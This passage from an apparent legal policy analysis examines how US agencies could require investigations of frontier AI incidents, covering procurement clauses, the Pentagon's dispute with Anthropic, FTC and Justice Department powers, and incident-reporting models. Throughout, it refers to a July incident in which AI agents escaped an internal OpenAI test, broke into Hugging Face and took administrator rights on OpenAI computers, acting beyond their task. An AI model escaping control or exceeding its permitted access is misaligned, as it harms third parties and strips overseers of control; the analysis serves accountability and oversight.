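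The developer would have a much stronger case if it could show that officials were punishing it for its opinions. If an official offered to approve a release on the condition that the company accept investigators and stop criticising the administration's AI policy, *Vullo* would very probably forbid the second condition. A company might also win without such an explicit offer if it could prove that officials demanded an investigation because of its public criticism, and that competitors with similar incidents had faced no such demand.

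A developer would still have to decide whether suing was worth the delay. GPT-5.6 was held back for about two weeks and Fable 5 for less than three, but a lawsuit over officials' motives could easily take months to reach a hearing with evidence.

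## Can federal contracts require a developer to accept an investigation?

Yes, a federal contract can require this if the developer wants to sell to the government and the investigation is clearly connected to what the government is buying. An agency can write the duty into a contract, and a company that signs has consented, so officials don't need a subpoena or a new statute. The contract can also give private investigators access, which matters because they have no powers of their own under the Defense Production Act. But a developer can turn the business down, and the direct contracts are small relative to the size of these companies. Courts would also be sceptical of a clause that covered internal tests unrelated to anything the government had bought.

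### The President's power over purchasing

Presidents set general conditions for federal contractors mainly under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed the Act to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services, and the Act lets the President issue the policies and directives he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to set conditions on subjects as different as wages and vaccines, so courts have had to decide how closely a condition must relate to economy and efficiency.

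The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price increases, then ordered agencies to give large contracts only to companies that certified they were keeping to them. Unions argued that this made a voluntary programme compulsory without any decision by Congress. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economical purchasing. If contractors held down their prices, the government would pay less. The court also warned that it was not giving the President unlimited authority.

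In 1996 the same court struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed employers to do that. In 2003 it upheld President George W. Bush's order requiring contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union, although the order's connection to efficiency was loose.

Under these rulings, an agency could easily defend an investigation into a model it had bought. A buyer has an ordinary interest in learning why a product failed, and a supplier that keeps losing control of its models will cost the government money in repairs and delays.

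### What the vaccine cases changed

In September 2021 President Biden used the 1949 Act to make contractors require Covid-19 vaccination for their employees. He reasoned that fewer absences would make contractors more efficient. Three regional appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, held that he had probably exceeded the Act, which in their view let the President improve the government's purchasing but not set public health policy through contractors' workforces. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed in 2023 but withdrew its ruling after Biden revoked the order, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

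Courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits sided with the President, while the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the Act did not authorise the increase. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025. One way to reconcile the Fifth Circuit's positions on wages and vaccination is that wages are part of the cost of performing a contract, whereas a vaccination also affects employees outside work.

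An investigation duty looks more like the wage order, because it concerns how a supplier runs its business. But where a company sues would matter. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so either could sue in the Ninth Circuit, which read the Act narrowly in its wage ruling. The government would much rather defend the order in Washington, where *Kahn* is still binding.

President Trump relied on the Act again on 20 November 2026, in Executive Order 14438. The order requires contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of those that disobey, the same article reports. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. The order affects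 tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). No court has yet ruled on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*.

The November order's efficiency argument is that officials who fear leaks to Congress will share less with contractors, who will then do worse work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. An order on AI investigations would be more directly connected to purchasing. Still, if a court strikes down the November order by reading the Act narrowly, developers will cite that ruling.

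The November order could also affect the investigators. If an agency hired METR as a contractor and a congressional committee then asked METR for its findings, METR would have to tell the White House about the request. It might also have to withhold some of its communications with officials.

### The closest existing clauses

Many defence contractors already accept something close to an incident investigation. A standard Pentagon clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, protects sensitive defence information on contractors' computers. When a contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects the information or the system holding it, the contractor must:

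- report the incident within 72 hours;
- check which computers, accounts and data the intruder may have reached;
- preserve images of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report;
- give the Pentagon, on request, any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis.

The Pentagon may share what it receives with outside organisations that help to diagnose an incident, so it can already bring in private experts. But the clause would have covered the July attack only if OpenAI's agents had reached a system involved in defence work. It also doesn't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract for prototypes that doesn't automatically include the standard clauses. The Pentagon would have to negotiate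 similar terms with each company, but could do so without changing any regulation.

In October 2023, the councils that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, proposed a broader rule for all agencies, which is still pending. It would require contractors whose work involves information technology to report a security incident within eight hours and send updates every 72 hours. After an incident, the contracting agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would get full access to the relevant systems and could question staff.

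The councils had not issued a final rule by spring 2025, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation. The proposal is not binding without a final rule, but an agency could use its wording in a contract. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### A clause for AI suppliers

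An agency could keep the structure of the Pentagon's clause and change what triggers it, from an intruder getting in to a model getting out. In plain words, the clause might say:

- The supplier tells the agency within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has escaped its controls or entered computers without permission.
- From that moment the supplier deletes nothing relevant. It keeps the logs, transcripts and security alerts, and a copy of the model, for at least a year.
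- Within ten days the supplier admits an investigator from the approved list.
- The investigator may read the records, interview staff and watch the supplier rerun the model, as far as this is necessary to find the cause.
- The investigator reports to the agency and the supplier at the same time.
- If the supplier refuses any of this, the agency may end the contract.

The clause also has to bind the developer, even when the government gets the model through another company. The Pentagon has used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the clause bound only the partner, investigators could inspect the partner's platform but not the laboratory that trained the model. The partner would therefore have to put the same terms in its own contract with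 the developer.

Agencies could include a clause requiring developers to accept investigations in new contracts and ask for it at renewal, but they generally can't add it to a signed contract without the supplier's agreement. The government would normally have to publish a rule for all agencies for public comment 60 days before it took effect. When agencies buy ordinary commercial products, they can generally add only terms that follow commercial practice or carry out a law or an executive order. An executive order requiring the clause would therefore help agencies include it in these purchases.

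### Incidents that never touched a government system

The July attack began in an internal test, and no federal agency was running the agents. A clause like this one might still have covered part of the attack, because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released. An agency that had bought GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably ask why the model had taken part in a break-in, since it might do something similar on the agency's own network.

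Almost all the other agents ran on a research model that OpenAI was not selling, so the agency would need another way to connect the incident to its purchase. One possible connection is that agents later gained administrator rights on a cluster of OpenAI's computers. If those computers stored the weights of a model the agency used, or processed the agency's data, the takeover put the purchase at risk. Otherwise, the agency could only argue that an escape anywhere in the company is evidence of how carefully OpenAI works in general.

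*Kahn* gives that argument some support, since Carter's limits covered a company's wages and prices generally, not just those on federal work. The vaccine rulings are a serious obstacle, because the judges objected to using contracts to regulate matters well beyond the purchase. A duty to open every internal experiment to investigators would be open to the same objection.

The agency could improve its chances by limiting the clause to incidents that involve the model it bought, a closely related model, or the systems that store and protect either. The supplier would still have to report every escape and, if one fell outside the clause, explain why within a few days. The agency would then learn the basic facts about most escapes, even when it had no right to send investigators.

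Having an agency negotiate the clause would also be legally safer than having the President impose it on every contractor. The vaccine and wage cases were about general orders under the 1949 Act. An agency negotiating a single contract can rely on its ordinary purchasing authority, and a developer that signed the clause to win the work would struggle to argue later that the agency had no right to ask for it.

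### How much business is at stake?

The best-known direct deals date from 2025. That year the Pentagon made agreements with four frontier developers, and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, arranged very cheap access to their models.

| Developer | Pentagon agreement, 2025 | Offer to other agencies, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | $1 per agency |
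| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | $1 per agency |
| Google | Up to $200 million | $0.47 per agency |
| xAI | Up to $200 million | $0.42 per agency |
| Meta | None of this kind | Free use of its Llama models |

These sums are too small to force a company to do something it strongly opposes. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. An agency that pays a dollar for a year's access has even less leverage. Meta was giving its models away, so it had almost nothing to lose.

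Some developers have more at stake in other government business. Google is one of four companies that share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also runs SpaceX, which has government launch contracts worth billions. But a condition on AI investigations in a rocket contract would probably fail the test in *Kahn*, because it would have little to do with buying rockets economically.

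The government has much more leverage over a developer through the developer's other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Many of those customers buy Claude for their own use and also work for the Pentagon. If the government can make them stop buying it, Anthropic would lose many times the value of the $200 million agreement.

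### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the government tried to make Anthropic accept a contract term on how the military could use Claude. The dispute did not involve an incident, but two courts have since ruled on what the government may do when an AI supplier refuses a contract term.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms of use already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare at the time. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

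Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

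The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access, most of them within hours.

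Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, a 2010 law on the Pentagon's sensitive computer systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the memorandum behind the California case, Under Secretary Emil Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile" party. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

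### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic challenged its designation under the 2010 law in a California court. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. No statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to end unrelated business with the company. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them, and that they should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

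Lin's order leaves the government free to choose its suppliers and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company had barely argued the point.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. That Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions. It held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough given the urgency. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government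 could now designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked, even lawful terms applied in good faith.

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision because the 2010 law is narrower. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on retaliation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

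For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

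### What could refusing an investigation cost?

An agency could buy from someone else if a developer refused an investigation clause, and neither ruling casts doubt on that. If the developer signed the clause and then blocked investigators, the agency could end the contract for breach and might try to debar the company from new federal work.

The government would have a weaker legal case if it told other companies to stop doing business with the developer. Lin rejected a general boycott because no statute authorises one. The 2018 Act does let the Pentagon keep a designated company's products out of its contractors' Pentagon work, but the limits of that ban are unclear. The National Law Review questions whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract. It expects some contractors to stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, so the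 developer could lose more business than the ban requires.

Refusing an investigation probably would not justify a designation under the 2018 Act. The National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could cover any supplier that can send software updates. The Pentagon might therefore argue that a developer with an unexplained escape could supply an altered or unreliable model. But the Act concerns what someone may do to a product, and withholding files does nothing to the product, so the Pentagon would need evidence about the model itself.

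The Act also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An outside investigation is an obvious less intrusive measure, so the Pentagon would have a better case for excluding a developer that had already refused the Pentagon's offer of one.

Officials would also have to avoid the conduct that lost them the California case, which was their reaction when one company refused Hegseth's January instruction. The instruction applied to every AI supplier and looked like ordinary purchasing policy, but the reaction included a public attack on the company's "arrogance" and a ban far wider than the disagreement. An investigation clause with the same terms for every supplier and a stated consequence for refusing would be much easier to defend than a demand made only of a company that had just criticised the President.

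### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The government could also ask for investigations through agreements that involve no purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), examine their models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which doesn't list Meta.

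These agreements are voluntary and mainly concern what a model can do, particularly in hacking and biology. A developer and the centre could add terms on incidents, under which the developer would promise to tell the centre if a model escapes, preserve the evidence and admit an outside investigator under agreed confidentiality rules. The centre's staff already know how to test these models, so the developer could also let them rerun the one that failed. Officials would probably struggle to compel a rerun under the Defense Production Act.

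But the centre should not be the only investigator. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts the centre's independence and notes that it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The centre also depends on the companies for early access to new models, so it has a continuing reason to stay on good terms with them. An agreement that named an outside investigator in advance, and let that investigator publish without the developer's approval, would avoid the main weaknesses of the July inquiry.

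A developer could still withdraw from the agreement after an incident. Agencies could discourage this by buying frontier models only from companies that had accepted the investigation terms and kept to them. A supplier that broke its promise to the centre would lose its federal sales, but this would not deter a developer that sold nothing to the government.

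## What can the FTC and the Justice Department demand under laws they already enforce?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a frontier developer, even one that sells nothing to the government. The FTC enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it is already using these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Justice Department can obtain more through grand juries and search warrants, but only when investigating a possible crime. Neither agency can make a company let in an independent investigator just because an incident has happened. The FTC can place an outside assessor in a company for 20 years, but only if the company agrees or the FTC first wins in court.

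### The FTC's tools

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer written questions about their conduct and practices, even if it doesn't suspect that anyone has broken the law. On 28 October 2026 it sent such orders to nine companies, asking how they use personal data to set prices and pay, and gave them 45 days to answer (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received section 6(b) orders in January 2024 about their partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (O'Brien, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, 2024). FTC staff published their findings a year later, which would be far too slow after an AI system's escape.

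A civil investigative demand is a subpoena that the FTC uses to investigate a possible violation. The demand must describe the suspected conduct and the law it may have broken. The FTC can send one to anyone who holds relevant evidence, including a cloud provider or an outside investigator. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient doesn't comply, a court can order it to and punish defiance of that order as contempt.

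The FTC can also bring a case over deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

| Tool | What it obtains | Who enforces it | Who outside the FTC may see the material |
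| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 6(b) order | Written reports and answers | A court, usually at the Attorney General's request; late reports can also bring daily penalties | Experts the FTC hires, if they agree in writing to keep it secret |
| Civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers and testimony | A court, at the request of the FTC's own lawyers | The same hired experts, or others if the company agrees |
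| Unfair or deceptive practices case | Further evidence before trial, and an order to change the company's conduct | The commission and the courts | Expert witnesses, usually under a secrecy order; the public may see evidence used at trial |

The FTC could therefore hire METR, the nonprofit whose staff examined the July breach, to read a developer's logs, but METR could not publish what it read. The FTC can publish its own report if it leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. None of these tools clearly lets the FTC or its experts run a company's model.

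### The investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Accounts differ on when it began. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says it began that summer, while *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. Reuters, cited in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that escaped control.

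On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that outside AI organisations will receive demands later. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

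Anthropic was presenting its share sale to investors that day. It warned in its filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. OpenAI said it would work constructively with the FTC. As of 4 November, the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had not given a date for the testimony.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. If a company told customers that it kept its test models securely contained and knew that it didn't, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary claim. An unfairness claim over the July attack would be harder because the injured parties were Hugging Face and its users, many of whom may never have bought anything from OpenAI. But in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Accusearch, which sold people's private phone records to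 strangers, even though the people harmed weren't Accusearch's customers. The FTC would still have to show that the July attack caused substantial injury.

The FTC's focus on consumers also limits what it is likely to learn. Its lawyers need to know what a company promised, what it did and who was harmed. They can ask why hundreds of AI agents joined an attack, and they have the power to get the transcripts, but they could win a deception case without finding out why.

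FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reports. But the agents in the July breach often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Ferguson's view makes it easier to hold a company responsible, because the company can't blame the model. It could also make his agency less likely to investigate why the models ignored the limits of the test, which engineers need to know to prevent another escape.

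Ferguson is unlikely to treat the inquiry as the first step towards a permanent inspection system. He has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for regulation that would give them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He and President Trump both say they will strictly enforce existing law instead.

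### Why METR's place in the inquiry matters

The investigators of the July breach also wrote a private report, which contains material that OpenAI kept out of the public one. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from obeying a lawful subpoena, so the FTC could demand the private report.

This would give the government a fuller account without another six-day visit. It could also make companies warier of outside investigators. A developer that lets METR read its internal messages would risk the FTC reading METR's notes while preparing a lawsuit. It might have its lawyers hire the investigator so that it could claim the work was legally privileged. A presidential directive could reduce the problem by telling agencies to seek evidence from the developer first and turn to the investigator only if the developer had destroyed or withheld it.

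### How a settlement brings in an outside assessor

The FTC's order against Zoom, which became final in early 2021, is a typical data-security settlement. The FTC alleged that Zoom had told users their video meetings had end-to-end encryption when it kept keys that could unlock them. It also alleged that Zoom had secretly installed software that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser on Mac computers. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations.

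Under the order, Zoom must run a detailed security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Zoom selects the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice. Zoom must give the assessor all relevant material that isn't legally privileged, and the assessor can't base a finding only on what management says. Zoom must also report data breaches to the FTC.

A similar order against a frontier developer could solve several of the problems with the July inquiry. The company could no longer veto access, and it would risk penalties if it misled the assessor. The usual assessment takes place on a schedule, so it is still an audit rather than an incident investigation. But the FTC could negotiate an extra clause requiring the assessor to also investigate each escape and report its cause to the FTC.

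To impose such an order, the FTC must first issue a complaint, which requires reason to believe that the company broke the law. The company can then agree to terms or fight the case. If it fights, the FTC must prove a violation, and the company can appeal, so an assessor might not start work for years. The terms must also be reasonably related to the violation. For example, a company that lied about encryption would have a good argument against an order covering its experiments with autonomous agents.

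Courts can also throw out an order because its terms are too vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court did this to the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, which required "reasonable" data security without saying what the company had to do. The FTC has written more specific orders since then. It would find specific terms harder to write for containing a swarm of AI agents, because engineers have no standards for that as settled as their long-established ones for encryption.

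Companies risk FTC penalties mainly once they are under an FTC order. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the agency generally can't fine a company for first breaching the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company that breaks an FTC order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply can count as a new violation.

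### When nobody meant to hack anyone

The Justice Department enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Most of its hacking offences require that someone "intentionally" accessed a computer without authorisation. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a bank has that intention, but if a model breaks out of a test and attacks a company that nobody at the developer had in mind, it is hard to identify a person who intended the access.

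The model's apparent purpose can't supply the missing criminal intent, because the law doesn't treat a model as a person who can commit a crime. A company can commit one, but normally through employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. OpenAI's staff told agents to break into test software, but nothing made public shows that the staff wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

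The nearest precedent is the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he hadn't meant to do damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into computers without permission, and the government didn't have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI's position is different because its staff apparently didn't intend the unauthorised access.

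Prosecutors would have a better case if someone at the company had watched the attack begin and let it continue. They would examine the security alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the decision to restart testing on 7 July. Restarting after a warning might be reckless, but recklessness about whether an agent will escape isn't the same as intending it to break into another company. A court might be harsher on a manager who deliberately avoided learning what the agents were doing, though it would still have to read the statute broadly.

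Stanciuc (2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents (*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Some senators want to remove that doubt through a bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Prosecutors may find it easier to charge a company for what it does after an incident than for the incident itself. Destroying logs to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and so is knowingly lying to federal officials about what happened. Neither charge requires proof that anyone intended the original break-in.

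### What prosecutors could obtain and what they could publish

Federal prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas to gather evidence without first showing probable cause. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, could demand transcripts, security alerts and internal messages, and question engineers under oath. The engineers could refuse to incriminate themselves, but the company has no such right. The company could challenge a subpoena as unreasonable, though judges usually give grand juries wide latitude.

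With a search warrant, FBI agents can arrive without notice and copy servers before anyone deletes anything. A warrant could probably also cover a copy of the model, which government experts could rerun in a secure laboratory. No other federal power gives the government such direct access to a model whose owner won't cooperate. But a judge can issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. If the escape was an accident and nobody lied about it, the Justice Department may be unable to meet that test.

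A criminal investigation is also a poor way to inform the public about an incident. Federal rules bar prosecutors and the officials helping them from disclosing what happens before a grand jury. Prosecutors can share material with government personnel who assist the case, but courts haven't settled when a private contractor counts as government personnel. An independent investigator therefore couldn't expect to see the evidence and then publish a report. The public may learn a great deal at trial if prosecutors bring charges, but it may learn nothing if they decide that nobody committed a crime, even if the grand jury found out exactly how the model escaped.

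The Justice Department can use the False Claims Act, a civil law, to demand documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects that a developer selling to the government knowingly lied to get paid. It can show the material to outside consultants. The law doesn't apply to a developer that made no false claim, but it would be a promising option if a developer had assured an agency that its models couldn't leave their test networks while its own staff knew otherwise.

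On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An accident in a developer's own laboratory does not clearly fit that list. The task force will write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes and on judging companies' compliance measures, which could explain when a careless developer becomes a suspect. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case, which will probably slow them down, according to the same article.

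### The reporting order for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration created a mandatory incident-reporting system without a new law. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. It relied on a general power, granted by Congress long before such cars were on the road, to require information from vehicle and equipment makers about possible safety defects.

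The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. A fuller report was due ten days after the company learned of the crash. A company that failed to report faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day. The agency has amended the order several times, and in 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days.

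The order soon led to a case about an incomplete report. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. It paid the highway agency $1.5 million in 2024, and then $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Because Cruise had a duty to report, the government could punish its dishonesty without first deciding whether the driving software was negligently designed.

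No agency has equivalent powers over frontier models. The Commerce Department could try to use the Defense Production Act to require reports, but it would need to connect each question to national defence. The FTC may be better placed, because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require reports through "general or special orders". It could order each frontier developer to file a report within three days of a model escaping. In the 1970s the FTC used the section to collect annual financial reports from hundreds of large manufacturers, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. Requiring reports after an incident would be a new use of the section, but only a small stretch of its text.

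The FTC would face some practical obstacles. An order to all the leading AI developers would probably need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The FTC's personalised pricing study covered nine companies, just below the threshold for that approval. The penalty for a late report is only several hundred dollars a day, so the FTC would have to rely on a court order. The agency also employs many more lawyers and economists than people who can explain why a model left its test network.

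### Can the President tell the FTC what to do?

Until 2026, the President could remove an FTC commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June that year, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional, overturning *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that also concerned an FTC commissioner. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

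The case was about firing commissioners and didn't decide whether the President may direct a particular investigation. That open question gives a developer little protection in practice, because the President could fire commissioners who refused his order to send a demand to a company whose model had escaped. In February 2025, Trump had already ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulations for White House review and to follow his and the Attorney General's reading of the law.

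The commission is also unlikely to resist. Only two of its five seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Trump has nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the commission's consumer protection work, to a third seat.

A presidential directive could tell the FTC to open an inquiry after every serious AI incident, hire outside experts to analyse the evidence, and ask for a clause on incident investigations in any settlement. It couldn't give the FTC powers that Congress withheld, and judges would still decide whether to enforce the agency's demands and whether a company had broken the law. Officials would also need to treat competitors alike. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and its win in California against the Pentagon's measures shows that a court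 may block government action that punishes a company for its criticism.

White House control also has a drawback for the public, because the President can stop an investigation as well as start one. If a company close to the administration had an embarrassing escape, nothing in *Slaughter* would protect a commissioner who insisted on finding out why it happened.

### The Super Intelligence Force

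The Super Intelligence Force already connects these agencies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. According to Crowell & Moring, Ferguson helps him lead it, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force's tasks include considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

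Clayton says developers are responsible for what their models do. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of models that hack websites, MeriTalk reports. After the visa applications came to light, he said the administration had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The Force also expects companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, RMF24 reports. None of these statements names a statute that requires companies to take these steps.

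In an interview shortly before his appointment, Clayton said that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department could deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Product liability is mostly state law, and injured people enforce it by suing. A victim such as Hugging Face could obtain logs and question engineers through a lawsuit, but the President can't order it to sue, and a confidential settlement could end the case before anyone else saw the evidence. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law needs three changes before it will hold companies properly accountable for what their systems do.

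According to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael said on 4 November that the Force would publish a list "in the next week or two" of the laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories. He wanted to reassure the public before "535 legislators" wrote a law that could kill the industry. The Force doesn't appear to have published the list by early December. Its full report is due about 1 February 2027.

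## Who would be on the approved list, and who would choose from it?

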